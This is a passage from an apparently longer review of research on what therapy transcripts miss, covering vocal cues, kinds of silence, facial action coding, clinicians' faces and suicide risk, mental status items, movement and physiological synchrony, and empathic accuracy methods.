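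The team added up the Z values for the ten steps ahead, divided the sum by the square root of ten, and did the same for the ten steps back. The two totals give the position of a point on a map, which is why the method is called polar coordinate analysis. If both totals are positive and the point is more than 1.96 from the centre, the two behaviours tend to come before and after each other. This was true of patients' emotional voices and the therapist's attention to their feelings.

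The links for voice were much weaker than those for words. The strongest positive link between two kinds of utterance had a Z of 12.3, and no positive link for voice had a Z above 3.2. But the strong links are partly a result of the coding method. If the therapist asks a patient about his father and he answers, the coders record a question followed by cooperation, and they take both codes from the words. A link between voice and cooperation is more informative because one code comes from the voice and the other from the words.

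The weaker links also need care because the team ran about 1,500 tests, combining eight starting behaviours, 20 lags and eight or 11 possible responses. About 75 of these would pass the threshold by chance, and the researchers describe no correction for this. They had predicted from earlier studies which voices and interruptions would go with cooperation, so chance is a less likely explanation for the overall pattern than for any single result.

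Even when a patient says more after the therapist's voice warms, the voice may also not be the cause. Someone who arrives in a talkative mood may draw a warmer voice from the therapist and also say more regardless of her voice. The 6,232 turns come from seven patients and one therapist, so nobody can tell which patterns are common to therapy and which are particular to her.

The coders judged the alliance from transcripts alone, so their labels have the same limit as the labels researchers used to test transcript-only models. They still marked 51% of the patients' coded turns as indirect ruptures, such as changing the subject or avoiding a feeling, and under 2% as direct ruptures. Careful readers can therefore find a good deal of withdrawal in the words.

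The study's evidence on "nonverbal cues" covers voice and interruptions, but not the face or body, in the early sessions of mildly troubled students. The researchers did not measure whether the patients got better and list this as a task for later work.

### Kinds of silence

In ordinary conversation, people rarely leave a gap of more than about a second. Longer silences are common in therapy, and researchers usually count only those of three seconds or more, because they regard shorter ones as hesitations, according to *Silence after narratives by patients in psychodynamic psychotherapy* (2024).

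Early studies measured how long the silences lasted and looked for a relation with the alliance or the outcome, with inconclusive results. The psychologist Heidi Levitt thought that they were treating different things as one. For *Sounds of silence in psychotherapy* (2001), seven patients described in interviews what had been going on in their minds during particular pauses in a session. Their answers produced seven types of pause:

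- emotional, when a feeling takes over
- expressive, when the patient is looking for the right words
- reflexive, when the patient is thinking something through
- disengaged, when the patient is backing away from the subject
- interactional, when the patient is wondering about the therapist or what the therapist wants
- mnemonic, when the patient is trying to remember something
- associational, when one topic leads to another

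Later studies treat emotional, expressive and reflexive pauses as productive, disengaged and interactional ones as obstructive, and the other two as neutral.

Frankel, Levitt and colleagues (2006), in *Assessing silent processes in psychotherapy*, tested whether the type of silence is related to how well patients do. They took the three patients with the best outcomes and the three with the worst from a trial of client-centred therapy for depression, in which the therapist mostly listens and reflects. Across 90 sessions they coded 1,503 silences, about 17 a session. As they had predicted, the successful patient-therapist pairs had more of the productive kinds. But there were only six pairs, and picking the extremes makes any difference look larger than it would in a normal group of patients. Patients who are recovering may also be more able to reflect.

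Stringer, Levitt and colleagues (2010), in *A study of silent disengagement and distressing emotion in psychotherapy*, found that disengaged pauses predicted worse scores on a depression questionnaire soon afterwards. Over the longer term, the pauses predicted worse scores only on the questions about negative views of oneself. They didn't predict scores on the Outcome Questionnaire-45, a broader measure of how patients were doing.

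*Silence Is Golden* (Hill, Kline and colleagues, 2019) examined 183 silences in the first five and last five sessions of one successful 73-session psychodynamic therapy. In most of them, the patient paused mid-turn to reflect and then went on. A single case can't show that such pauses helped, but it shows where to look for them, though automatic transcripts time them badly.

There is also evidence against giving silence too much weight. *The silent treatment* covered silences of 0.2 to 24 seconds after the therapist finished speaking. The researchers estimated patients' emotional expression from the arousal in their voices and from whether their words were positive or negative. It stayed much the same however long the silence had been, and the researchers saw no persuasive evidence that silence leads patients to process or express emotion. This fits the idea that length alone tells you little.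 But 0.2 seconds is a normal gap between speakers, so many of these silences were probably not the kind that Levitt's patients had described.

Coders classify silences largely by what comes before and after them, which is mostly words. If a transcript marked every pause and its length, a model could probably classify many of them too, although it would miss a sigh or tears.

### Coding the face

Most researchers who study the face use the Facial Action Coding System, developed by the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen. It breaks expressions into 44 action units, each produced by one muscle or a few. Unit 12 pulls up the corners of the lips, and unit 6 raises the cheeks and wrinkles the skin around the eyes. Researchers have traditionally treated a smile with both units, called a Duchenne smile, as a sign of real pleasure, and a smile with unit 12 alone as polite or social. Recent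 research is mixed on how reliable this distinction is.

Trained coders can agree very closely. In *Facial Affective Behavior in Borderline Personality Disorder* (2020), they reached a kappa of 0.93 for spotting facial events and 0.90 for naming the emotion. The second figure measures how consistently they applied the same rules, not whether the patient felt the emotion, which is harder to determine.

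The method is slow. In *Smiling doctor, satisfied patient* (2025), a study of medical students, a certified coder needed about 20 hours for one seven-minute consultation, so the team coded only the students' faces, not the patients'. At that rate, a 50-minute therapy session would take over 140 hours for each face. This is the main reason such studies involve so few people. For instance, Datz, Wong and Löffler-Stastka (2019), in *Interpretation and Working through Contemptuous Facial Micro-Expressions Benefits the Patient-Therapist Relationship*, used 22 psychiatric interviews from a Vienna hospital and call their work exploratory.

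Observers can save time by coding only the moments that matter. *The Clinical Relevance of Interdisciplinary Research on Affect Regulation* (2021) describes a procedure in which judges first find the ruptures and repairs in a session, and facial coders then work through only those passages. A 2024 review, *The role of interpersonal coordination dynamics in alliance rupture and repair processes*, found two studies that had used the system to code faces during ruptures. In both, patients were more likely to look away from the therapist, but one study linked ruptures with more negative emotion on the patient's face and the other with more positive emotion.

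The positive expressions are less odd than they sound, because people also smile to get through awkward moments. In *The unbearable lightness of laughting* (2025), researchers watched recordings of five therapies conducted by trainees and found that people smiled for different reasons. In one therapy, patient and therapist often exchanged friendly smiles that matched what they were saying. In another, a patient laughed while describing how she had put her arms round her partner after an argument and he had asked her to move back a little. She had taken this as a rejection, but he only wanted her to shift position. To ask her about the laugh, someone would need both her words, which explain what happened, and her face, which shows that she found it funny or wanted it to seem funny.

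### The psychiatrist's face and the next suicide attempt

Patients' words are often an unreliable guide to suicide risk. Many patients who die by suicide deny having suicidal thoughts in their last conversation with a mental health professional. People can also go quiet in a crisis. In *Shared understanding of resilient practices in the context of inpatient suicide prevention*, a woman with bipolar disorder explained that she doesn't tell anyone when she is suicidal, but that staff who know her can see it in her face and her silence.

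A psychiatrist in Geneva interviewed 59 people who had come to the emergency ward after a suicide attempt. She had not seen their files, and after each interview she rated the risk of another attempt on a four-point scale. Over the next two years, 11 of the patients made another attempt. *Doctor's and Patients' Facial Expressions and Suicide Reattempt Risk Assessment* (Archinard, Haynal-Reymond and Heller, 2000) compared them with 11 of the 48 who did not. The psychiatrist's face had been more active with the patients who later made another attempt. Those patients had also looked down more and moved their mouths more when they weren't speaking.

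In a later conference paper, *Predicting suicide risk from patients' and therapists' facial expressions* (2002), Haynal reports that the team had matched the two groups on sex, age and number of previous attempts. Differences in the psychiatrist's behaviour, including activity around her eyes and how long she looked straight at the patient, put 18 to 20 of the 22 patients (82% to 91%) in the right group. Her written ratings were right for five (23%). Haynal concluded that she had perceived the risk accurately without being aware of it.

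There are several reasons to be careful with these numbers. The researchers appear to have picked the most telling of dozens of facial movements and measured their accuracy in the same 22 patients, which nearly always makes a prediction look more accurate than it is. All the interviews were with one psychiatrist. Her written score is also strangely low, since tossing a coin would get about half the patients right. Haynal doesn't explain how a rating on a four-point scale counted as correct or incorrect.

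Equal groups also make prediction look easier than it is on a ward, where most patients do not attempt suicide again. If predictions from the face had been right 86% of the time for all 59 patients, they would have flagged nine or ten of the 11 who tried again, along with about seven of the 48 who didn't.

Haynal wrote that the findings needed replicating. Gratch, Li and colleagues (2026) describe their study, *Using Automated Coding of Nonverbal Behavior During a Suicide Assessment*, as the first replication. They recruited 66 young adults in New York State through social media. Half had attempted suicide, come close to an attempt or prepared for one in the past year, and the other half had never had suicidal thoughts. Research assistants with master's degrees interviewed them by video call, using a standard set of questions about suicide. Software coded the interviewer's and participant's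 faces and head movements in the first three minutes. This took days, whereas human coding had taken more than two years.

The suicidal participants opened and closed their eyes and mouths faster than the others. The researchers had also expected the groups to differ in the facial action units they measured and in head movement, but found no difference in either. The interviewers' behavior differed between the groups in more ways. They moved their heads less and smiled less with suicidal participants. Gratch and colleagues then trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart, using different kinds of information.

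| Information the classifier used | People put in the right group | Suicidal participants identified |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's face and head | 68% | 59% |
| Interviewer's face and head | 77% | 81% |
| Depression questionnaire | 80% | 75% |
| Questionnaire plus selected behaviours of both people | 86% | 88% |

Surprisingly, the interviewer's face was more useful than the participant's in the Geneva result. But these interviewers were asking people about suicide, and some were answering yes. Gratch and colleagues suggest that the interviewers became stiller as they learned about the participants' histories. If so, the interviewers were reacting to the words, and a transcript of the same three minutes would directly show what they were reacting to. This explanation is weaker for Geneva, because every patient there had recently attempted suicide.

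The increase from 80% to 86% is also small, at four more people out of 65. The researchers had chosen the added behaviours because these differed between the groups in the same data.

Three months later, 28 of the suicidal participants filled in another questionnaire. Eight had made preparations or started an attempt that they or someone else had stopped. Those whose interviewers had smiled more at the start tended to report worse suicidal thoughts (r = 0.38), while the interviewers' own ratings of risk were unrelated to these later thoughts (r = -0.04). Both results resemble those of the Geneva study. However, the participants' original answers about suicidal thoughts predicted the later ones nearly as well as the smiles did (r = 0.33). Only the correlation with smiling was statistically significant, but with 28 people the difference between 0.33 and 0.38 is not meaningful.

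The smile measure is not very reliable. Human coders checked about 20% of the videos, and for unit 12 their agreement with the software that a smile was present was just 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. Overall agreement looked good mainly because both the software and the coders found no smile most of the time.

The replication supports the general idea that an interviewer's face can contain information that her rating doesn't, but the particular behaviours differed. The Geneva psychiatrist's face was more active with the patients at higher risk. The New York interviewers were mostly stiller with the suicidal group, though they smiled more with those who did worse later. Nobody has repeated the original test, in which the outcome was a further suicide attempt after a visit to an emergency ward.

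Evidence on the patients' own facial movement is also mixed. *Validation of Visual and Auditory Digital Markers of Suicidality* (2021) found that, among 20 psychiatric inpatients, those with more severe suicidal thoughts moved their faces less. Gratch and colleagues found no such difference in their younger, less acutely ill volunteers.

### What a clinical examination takes in

Clinicians routinely record what they see and hear in a mental status examination, a structured description of how the patient seemed during an interview, rather than by counting action units. Psychiatrists write one at a first assessment and often repeat it. The headings vary by clinic and may include perception and memory, but these seven are standard.

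| Item | What the clinician notes | In a plain transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Clothing, hygiene, weight, signs of injury or drug use | Lost |
| Movement | Restlessness, slowness, tremor, eye contact | Lost |
| Speech | Speed, volume, tone, how much the patient says | Partly preserved |
| Mood | How the patient reports feeling | Preserved, if someone asks |
| Affect | The emotion that the clinician sees and hears, and whether it fits the topic | Mostly lost |
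| Thought | Whether ideas connect; delusions, obsessions, suicidal ideas | Mostly preserved |
| Insight | Whether the patient understands that something is wrong and may need treatment | Mostly preserved |

These entries are based on what each item measures, not on a test of clinicians working from transcripts. Information that is usually lost sometimes appears in the transcript because someone mentions it, as when a therapist says "You look exhausted" or a patient apologises for pacing.

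Clinicians record mood and affect separately so that they can compare them. In the invented exchange about home, "I'm fine" is the mood, and the flat voice and the look at the floor are the affect.

Speech is the item that depends most on how the session was transcribed. A model can count the words in each answer and detect that answers are getting shorter from week to week. But unless the transcript includes timings, it can't tell that the patient is talking too fast to interrupt, which clinicians call pressured speech and look for in mania.

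Transcripts preserve disturbances of thought best, because patients describe their delusions in words. The exception is disorganised thinking, in which sentences break off or one idea doesn't lead to the next. Speech recognition software that writes what the speaker probably meant can repair a broken sentence and so remove the symptom from the transcript.

Whether losing appearance, movement and affect matters depends on how much a clinician can learn from them about how ill someone is. *Non-verbal behaviours as predictors for treatment response* (Grant, Vitkauskaite and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies that had recorded patients in at least two clinical interviews during treatment. The review covered the face and body but not the voice. Twenty studies qualified, with an average of 43 participants each. Fifteen studied depression, two schizophrenia, and three both.

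As depressed patients improved, they tended to smile more, show more expression in their faces and move their heads and bodies more. This makes sense, because slowed movement and social withdrawal are part of depression. The findings were more consistent for broad categories like these than for single facial movements. For schizophrenia, the reviewers found no change common to the studies. Antipsychotic medicines can affect movement, which makes any pattern harder to see.

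Grant and colleagues conclude that there is not yet enough evidence to define a profile of behaviour that marks improvement in either illness. The reviewers couldn't combine the numbers because the studies measured different things in different ways, with some coding the whole interview and others a short part of it.

Part of the link with depression may also be circular. Fourteen of the 20 studies measured improvement with the Hamilton Rating Scale for Depression, and researchers most often coded behaviour from an interview based on the same scale. For two of its items, the interviewer rates how slowed down and how agitated the patient appears. A patient who moves more freely will therefore score better partly because of the movement.

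Most of the studies compared behaviour and symptoms before and after treatment, and only two tested whether behaviour predicted later feelings or symptoms. In one, patients who touched themselves or nearby objects more at the start reported more negative feelings after treatment. In the other, patients who showed more positive emotion as a session went on had fewer symptoms later. Neither result shows what a transcript would miss, because a patient who starts to smile again may also start to say that things are better.

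## Measured coordination between patient and therapist

The observers who coded faces and voices mostly recorded one person at a time, but nonverbal synchrony involves both people at once. For example, a patient may sit forward and the therapist may shift in her chair two seconds later. A transcript leaves this out because it doesn't record what the listener was doing. Synchrony is probably the best-studied thing missing from transcripts, partly because software can measure it from ordinary video without slow coding by hand.

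### Counting changed pixels

Most studies of movement use motion energy analysis. A fixed camera films both people, and a researcher marks out an area of the picture for each person's head and another for the upper body. Software then compares each video frame with the one before and adds up how much the grey values of the pixels in each area have changed. Someone sitting still scores close to zero, and someone waving an arm scores high. This produces a series of numbers showing how much each person moved from moment to moment.

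The software doesn't identify the type of movement, so a nod, a shake of the head and a scratch of the nose can all give the same number. *Nonverbal synchrony of head- and body-movement in psychotherapy* (Ramseyer and Tschacher, 2014) counted a hand touching the face as head movement. By this measure, a therapist who answers a patient's shrug with a nod is in synchrony with the patient, but two people who sit motionless in identical postures are not.

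The method also needs steady lighting and people who stay in their seats. Ramseyer and Tschacher used only the first 15 minutes of each session and left out any stretch when someone got up, for example to use a flip chart. Nyman-Salonen, Kykyri and colleagues (2021), in *Nonverbal Synchrony in Couple Therapy Linked to Clients' Well-Being*, dropped one couple because a spouse's obsessive movements affected the data.

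### From movement to a score

The next step is to measure how closely the two series rise and fall together. Ramseyer and Tschacher cut each recording into windows of one minute, because people move differently at different points in a session. Within each window, the software correlates the patient's movement with the therapist's at the same instant. It then slides one series against the other, by up to five seconds in each direction, and correlates them again at each step. The size of the slide is the lag. For a lag of k, the correlation is

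r(k) = Σ(xₜ − x̄)(yₜ₊ₖ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xₜ − x̄)² × Σ(yₜ₊ₖ − ȳ)²]

where x is the patient's movement, y is the therapist's, t is the time, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over the part of the window where the two series overlap. With a positive lag, the therapist moves after the patient.

Here is an invented example with six seconds of movement, in which the therapist does whatever the patient did one second earlier.

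| Second | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's movement | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Therapist's movement | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The correlation is −0.429 at a lag of zero, because the therapist is still whenever the patient moves. It is exactly 1 at +1 second and −0.375 at −1 second. The usual procedure averages the absolute values, which gives (0.375 + 0.429 + 1) / 3, or 0.60. The average of the signed values is only 0.07.

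Researchers drop the signs because they also count it as coordination when one person regularly goes still as the other moves. But random movement then also scores above zero, so the score means little on its own. To find out what score chance would produce, Ramseyer and Tschacher shuffled the one-minute windows within each session 100 times, pairing the therapist's first minute with the patient's ninth, for example, and recalculated the score each time. The shuffled sessions contain the same movements, but neither person is responding to the other in the paired minutes. Other researchers instead pair recordings of people who never spoke to each other.

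Many studies then report how far the real score is from the shuffled ones:

effect size = (real score − average shuffled score) / standard deviation of the shuffled scores

If a session scores 0.090, and its shuffled versions average 0.080 with a standard deviation of 0.005, the effect size is 2.

Patients and therapists synchronise by this test. In the 2014 study, the average score was 0.089 for heads and 0.084 for bodies. The difference from the shuffled data was 0.74 standard deviations for heads but only 0.20 for bodies. *Facilitating dyadic synchrony in psychotherapy sessions* (2023) pooled eight studies and found that real pairs were far more coordinated than people paired at random. But any conversation would probably pass the test, because speakers gesture, listeners nod, and people take turns. Passing it also doesn't show whether the amount of synchrony is related to how therapy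 is going.

### Seventy patients in Bern

*Nonverbal synchrony in psychotherapy* (Ramseyer and Tschacher, 2011) was the first well-known study to measure coordination between patient and therapist. It used 104 sessions with 70 patients, drawn at random from a clinic's archive of filmed therapies. Patient and therapist were always of the same sex, because earlier research had found less synchrony in mixed pairs. The clinic had filmed the sessions years before anyone thought of this analysis, so patients and therapists weren't trying to synchronize their movements. Synchrony was higher in sessions where patients rated the relationship as good, and in therapies that reduced symptoms more.

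The 2014 paper used one session from each of the same 70 patients and measured synchrony separately for head and body movements. The table gives the correlations between synchrony and questionnaire scores.

| Questionnaire | Head synchrony | Body synchrony |
|---|---|---|
| Alliance, rated by the patient after the session | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| Confidence in solving one's problems, rated by the patient after the session | 0.29 | 0.38 |
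| Alliance, rated by the therapist after the session | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Treatment goals reached, rated by the patient at the end of therapy | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Change since the start of therapy, rated by the patient at the end | 0.26 | 0.14 |

Body synchrony was related mainly to how the session went, and head synchrony to how the whole therapy turned out. Ramseyer and Tschacher suggest that people have less conscious control over their bodies than over their heads, so body movement reflects the feeling of the moment, while head movement accompanies speech and agreement.

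The researchers had no hypothesis about this beforehand and call the findings exploratory. With 70 patients, a correlation of 0.33 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.10 to 0.52, and one of 0.15 has an interval of about −0.09 to 0.37, so the apparent advantage of heads in predicting outcome could easily be due to chance. The outcome correlations also come from questionnaires that asked patients to look back and judge their progress. The paper doesn't report the correlations for questionnaires filled in before and after therapy, which were weaker. Of the 70 sessions, 37 came from the last phase of therapy, when some patients had presumably improved already, and their synchrony may have been a result of getting better.

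### Later studies disagree

*The Self and Its Intersubjective Synchrony in Psychotherapy* (Lucherini Angeletti, Ventura and colleagues, 2025) summarises 18 studies of synchrony in movement or voice. These are five of the movement studies that followed the work in Bern, and most of them involved cognitive behavioural therapy.

| Patients | Synchrony and the alliance | Synchrony and how patients did |
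|---|---|---|
| 267 with social anxiety | More synchrony early on, better alliance at session 20 | Fewer interpersonal problems at the end if the therapist led, more if the patient led |
| 212 with various diagnoses | Not examined | Less synchrony early on, faster improvement in interpersonal problems |
| 143 with various diagnoses | No link | Lowest in patients who dropped out, medium in those who improved, highest in those who ended by agreement without improving |
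| 25, diagnoses not specified | More head synchrony, worse alliance | No link |
| 12, half with mood disorders | No link | More synchrony, less improvement in interpersonal problems |

The most consistent finding is that patients who dropped out had started therapy with less synchrony, which a second analysis of the 267 patients also found. In the study of 143 patients, the best results were associated with a medium amount of synchrony, a pattern that a simple correlation would miss.

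*Movement Synchrony in the Psychotherapy of Adolescents With Borderline Personality Pathology* reports mixed results from 356 sessions across 16 therapies. Patients in the more synchronous therapies improved more, but ratings given right after sessions were slightly lower when synchrony was higher.

Zilcha-Mano (2024) reports in *How Getting in Sync Is Curative* that every study that predicted a direction had predicted that more synchrony would be better. She argues against this assumption. In her theory, each person has a habitual level of synchrony, and therapy helps by moving it towards the normal range. Someone who adapts to everybody might need to synchronise less, and someone detached might need to synchronise more. This would explain the mixed results, but almost any result would fit the theory unless researchers first measure each patient's habitual level and say which way it should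 move.

Some evidence supports separating a person's habits from changes during therapy. *Nonverbal Synchrony and the Alliance in Psychotherapy for Major Depression* (Cohen, Ramseyer and colleagues, 2021) measured synchrony in each of 16 sessions with 86 patients, who rated the alliance every time. Synchrony was related to whether patients rated the alliance higher or lower than they usually did, but not to whether their ratings were generally high or low. Studies that compare different patients may therefore miss a link that exists within each therapy. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Bern correlation of 0.45 came from comparing different patients.

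Some of the disagreement may come from how synchrony is calculated. *Electrodermal synchrony of patient and therapist as a predictor of alliance (2025)*, which measured sweating instead of movement, scored the same 299 sessions with and without the minus signs. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.22, which is about 5% shared variance. Two teams could therefore analyse identical sessions, both report "synchrony", and reach different conclusions.

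### What the pooled results amount to

Gregorini, De Carli and colleagues (2025), in *Potential Role of Nonverbal Synchrony in Psychotherapy*, combined 11 studies of synchrony in movement and tone of voice. Synchrony correlated with the patient's rating of the alliance at 0.19 (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.35). Its correlation with outcome was 0.22, but the interval ran from −0.04 to 0.47, so the true value could be zero.

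A correlation of 0.19 means that synchrony and the alliance share 3.6% of their variance (0.19 squared). If both follow a normal distribution, about 56 of every 100 patients with above-average synchrony will also report an above-average alliance, compared with 50 if there were no link. Synchrony is therefore not much use for predicting a single patient's alliance. It predicts the alliance about as well as the emotion scores that Lalk and colleagues took from words alone (r = 0.20). These two correlations are not enough to tell whether a model using both measures would do better than a model using one.

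The alliance correlates only moderately with whether patients get better. *The role of interpersonal coordination dynamics in alliance rupture and repair processes* cites a meta-analysis of 295 studies that found a correlation of 0.28, or about 8% of the variance. If synchrony affected outcome only through the alliance, the expected correlation between synchrony and outcome would be 0.19 × 0.28, or about 0.05. A study would need around 3,000 patients to detect a correlation that small reliably.

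In *Association between nonverbal synchrony, alliance, and outcome in psychotherapy* (2025), Jennissen, Huber and colleagues combined 23 publications, which also included studies of bodily arousal and hormones, and found even less.

| What they correlated with synchrony | r | p |
|---|---|---|
| Alliance and outcome together | 0.03 | 0.644 |
| Alliance | 0.06 | 0.316 |
| Symptoms | −0.06 | 0.320 |
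| Alliance and outcome, vocal pitch only | −0.20 | 0.011 |
| Alliance and outcome, bodily arousal only | 0.32 | 0.006 |

The two meta-analyses contradict each other less than they seem to, because a true correlation of 0.06 with the alliance would fall within the interval that Gregorini and colleagues reported. The 23 publications came from only 13 trials, so the literature has fewer independent groups of patients than papers, as with the two Bern papers.

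Jennissen and colleagues also estimate that about 56% of the variation between results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. An average of 0.03 can therefore combine positive links in some settings with negative ones in others. *Facilitating dyadic synchrony in psychotherapy sessions*, which tallied 17 studies without calculating an average correlation, describes the overall link with outcomes as neutral to mildly positive.

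### Voices and sweat glands

Researchers can measure vocal synchrony from a sound recording alone by correlating the pitch of the two speakers over time. Individual studies agree with the negative result for pitch in the table. Lucherini Angeletti and colleagues describe one study of 52 patients, in which patients rated the alliance lower when the therapist's pitch led and theirs followed. In another study of 64 patients, more pitch synchrony was associated with worse social anxiety and more interpersonal problems at the end of therapy, although it had no relation to the alliance. One possible reason is that two voices can rise together because both people are getting annoyed.

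Slower changes in the voice may mean something different. In a study of five therapies, the therapists tended to slow down when their patients slowed to describe something in concrete, sensory detail. Five pairs are too few to generalise from, but the example shows why a single figure for "vocal synchrony" may mix good and bad signs.

Researchers usually measure bodily arousal by skin conductance, which rises as the hands sweat more. This happens when the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for action, becomes more active. *Electrodermal synchrony of patient and therapist as a predictor of alliance* recorded skin conductance from the fingers of 21 patients and their six therapists throughout cognitive behavioural therapy. Arousal in the two people usually rose and fell together, though in 17.7% of the sessions it tended to move in opposite directions. The patient's arousal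 more often changed first.

Overall synchrony was not related to any of the alliance ratings. Patient-led synchrony was higher when therapists rated the bond as stronger and when patients were less distressed, but it was not related to patients' own ratings of the bond. The researchers interpret this as the therapist's body responding to the patient's feelings. They found no link with improvement over the whole therapy, but they had outcome data for only 19 patients, which they say was too few.

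Other studies of skin conductance are somewhat more encouraging. In one, with 20 pairs, patients felt more understood by therapists whose arousal matched theirs. In another, with 31 people who had test anxiety, more synchrony went with a stronger bond, but only during an emotional imagery exercise and not during standard cognitive behavioural work. The 25 pairs in the table of movement studies also wore sensors, and patients' symptoms fell more in the pairs with more synchrony in skin conductance. But *Correlates of interpersonal physiological synchrony and sources of empirical heterogeneity*, a review of the field, concludes that after decades of work the psychological meaning of this synchrony "remains ambiguous".

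It is also odd to count bodily arousal among the things a transcript loses, because the therapist can't perceive the skin conductance of a patient's fingers either. If synchrony in arousal turns out to be the most informative kind, a model would need sensors, which clinics hardly ever use.

It is unclear how far different kinds of synchrony measure the same thing. Tourunen, Nyman-Salonen and colleagues (2022), in *Associations Between Sympathetic Nervous System Synchrony, Movement Synchrony, and Speech*, studied 12 couple therapies, each with two therapists. Synchrony in skin conductance was strongly correlated with synchrony in movement between clients and therapists (0.66 for body movement and 0.59 for head movement), but not between spouses or between the two therapists. Zilcha-Mano reports that links between different kinds of synchrony have generally not been strong.

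### When the patient confronts the therapist

Synchrony would be most useful if it revealed moments that don't show in the words, such as a polite withdrawal. Deres-Cohen, Dolev-Amit and colleagues (2021), in *Nonverbal Synchrony as a Marker of Alliance Ruptures*, tested this with 418 therapy sessions with 75 patients with depression. Pairs of trained students watched the videos in five-minute segments and marked each rupture as a confrontation or a withdrawal, with very high agreement for both kinds (0.94 and 0.95). Software measured synchrony in the usual way.

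Sessions with more confrontations than usual for that pair also had more synchrony (coefficient 0.19, standard error 0.09, p = 0.03). Withdrawals had no clear link to synchrony (coefficient −0.05, p = 0.28). Synchrony was also not related to whether the pair repaired the rupture or to ruptures that therapists reported.

For example, a patient the researchers call Mark began his sixth session by complaining that he couldn't see the point of the work and that it was making his depression worse. As the therapist answered, she matched his posture, leaned towards him and gestured a good deal. A minute later he said that he had no idea what felt right to him, and sat back, hardly moving. The coders marked this as a withdrawal.

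Deres-Cohen and colleagues offer several explanations. Conflict may itself synchronize people, since studies of couples have found their bodily arousal more closely linked during disagreements. Or the therapist may be working harder to stay in contact, so that synchrony acts as "social glue". The case fits the second idea, but the researchers proposed both after seeing the results. The evidence on conflict is also inconsistent, because some research outside therapy finds that people's movements are less coordinated when they argue. The software registers only movement, so it did not measure the matched posture in the example.

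These results don't help much with withdrawals, which are the hardest ruptures to detect from a transcript. Synchrony rose with ruptures like Mark's complaint, which a transcript-only model should already be able to find because the complaint is obvious from the words. The coders did recognise withdrawals on video, but they could not have done so from the amount of coordinated movement in the session. Synchrony may change for a few seconds during a withdrawal without noticeably changing the average over 50 minutes.

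High synchrony is also ambiguous. Cohen and colleagues had found, in patients from the same trial, that it was associated with better ratings of the alliance. A high score might therefore come from a session that went well or from one in which the patient was complaining, and the quickest way to find out would be to read the transcript.

### Does moving together build the alliance?

Many of these researchers hope that synchrony helps create a good relationship, in which case therapists could learn to use it. But people may also synchronise because they already get on, or something else may produce both the synchrony and the good relationship.

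There is good evidence that liking comes before synchrony at least sometimes. Nyman-Salonen and colleagues cite studies in which people synchronised more with partners they liked or wanted to get closer to, and less with someone who had turned up late. In therapy, a patient who trusts the therapist may be more inclined to look up, nod and lean in.

Experiments outside therapy show that synchrony can also change how people feel and act towards each other. Researchers typically have some people tap or walk in time with others while a control group does not. Tourunen and colleagues report that, across such experiments, synchrony had a medium effect on how helpful and cooperative people were afterwards, a small to medium effect on how close they felt and a small effect on their mood. Ramseyer and Tschacher cite related work in which people judged a computer-generated character more favourably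 if it copied their head movements. These results make it plausible that synchrony contributes to the bond between patient and therapist. They are less relevant to the rest of the alliance, since tapping in time with someone does not involve agreeing on what to do in treatment.

Lucherini Angeletti and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers made therapists feel either secure in close relationships or simply in a good mood before simulated clinical interviews with 18 pairs. The therapists' skin conductance tended to lead in the first condition and follow in the second, but the total amount of synchrony did not differ significantly. Because the researchers didn't manipulate synchrony directly or measure the alliance, the experiment shows only that who leads may depend on the therapist's state of mind.

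Observational studies can at least show what happened first. In the study of 267 patients, early synchrony predicted the alliance at session 20. Deres-Cohen and colleagues describe a link that runs in both directions in their group's data. These findings make it less likely that synchrony is only a result of a good alliance. But a patient who is starting to recover may move more freely in one session and rate the therapist more warmly in the next, without either causing the other.

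There are several plausible common causes:

- Depression could lower both. In a study of 93 patients, depressed patients and their therapists had less synchrony at the start than anxious patients and theirs, and it rose during treatment. Depressed people also tend to move less and may judge relationships more negatively.
- The therapist could raise both. In the data of Deres-Cohen and colleagues, differences between therapists accounted for about 26% of the variation in synchrony, although with only eight therapists that figure is uncertain. A lively, attentive therapist may get more movement from patients and also better ratings.
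- The conversation could affect both. Tourunen and colleagues found that spouses who talked more during couple therapy were less coordinated in their movements (r = −0.62 for bodies), and so were the two therapists. What people talk about, and how much, may also influence how they rate the session.

Cohen and colleagues compared each patient with that patient's own average. This removes the effects of stable differences, such as who the therapist is, but not of anything that changes from week to week, such as mood or topic.

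A proper test would randomly assign therapists to follow their patients' movements more or less closely, then compare the alliance. None of the 18 movement and voice studies that Lucherini Angeletti and colleagues list did this. Such a trial would be hard to do well, because a therapist concentrating on when to lean forward may listen less carefully, and a patient who notices may feel mocked. Video therapy might avoid these problems, since software could slightly delay or dampen the therapist's head movements on the patient's screen. Researchers have damped head movements in ordinary conversations between people who saw each other as animated faces. Doing so with patients would require their consent and probably a good deal of caution.

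Iacono Isidoro, Spagnuolo Lobb and colleagues (2026) have published the plan for a prospective observational study of synchrony and the alliance in Gestalt therapy, which pays close attention to the body and to what happens between patient and therapist in the moment.

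## Experiments that hide a channel from the observer

During a session the words, the voice and the body reach the therapist together, so studies of real sessions can't easily show how well someone would understand the patient without one of them. Experimenters can remove a channel by filming a person talking, then giving some observers the whole recording and others only the sound, the silent picture or a transcript. If the groups judge the person equally well, the missing channel added nothing the observers could use.

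### Scoring a guess about someone's mind

Most of this work uses the empathic accuracy method, which the psychologist William Ickes and his colleagues introduced around 1990 to measure how well one person infers what another is thinking and feeling from moment to moment. Hodges, Kezer and colleagues (2024) describe the procedure in *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links between Accurately Inferring Contents of Other People's Minds*. A researcher films someone in conversation. That person then watches the recording and writes down what they were thinking or feeling at particular points, which they often choose themselves. Observers watch the same recording, which stops at the same points, and write down their guesses. Raters score each guess by its similarity to the person's own report.

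Hall and Schmid Mast (2007), in *Sources of Accuracy in the Empathic Accuracy Paradigm*, filmed pairs of students who had eight minutes to agree on the most influential films of the past ten years. The student with more of their own choices on the final list won two dollars. The students' reports included "Stop going so fast", "beaten" and "BORED!" An observer who guessed that the student who wrote "BORED!" was uninterested and bored got the full two points, one who guessed "calm, just listening" got one, and one who thought the student was "kind of interested" got none.

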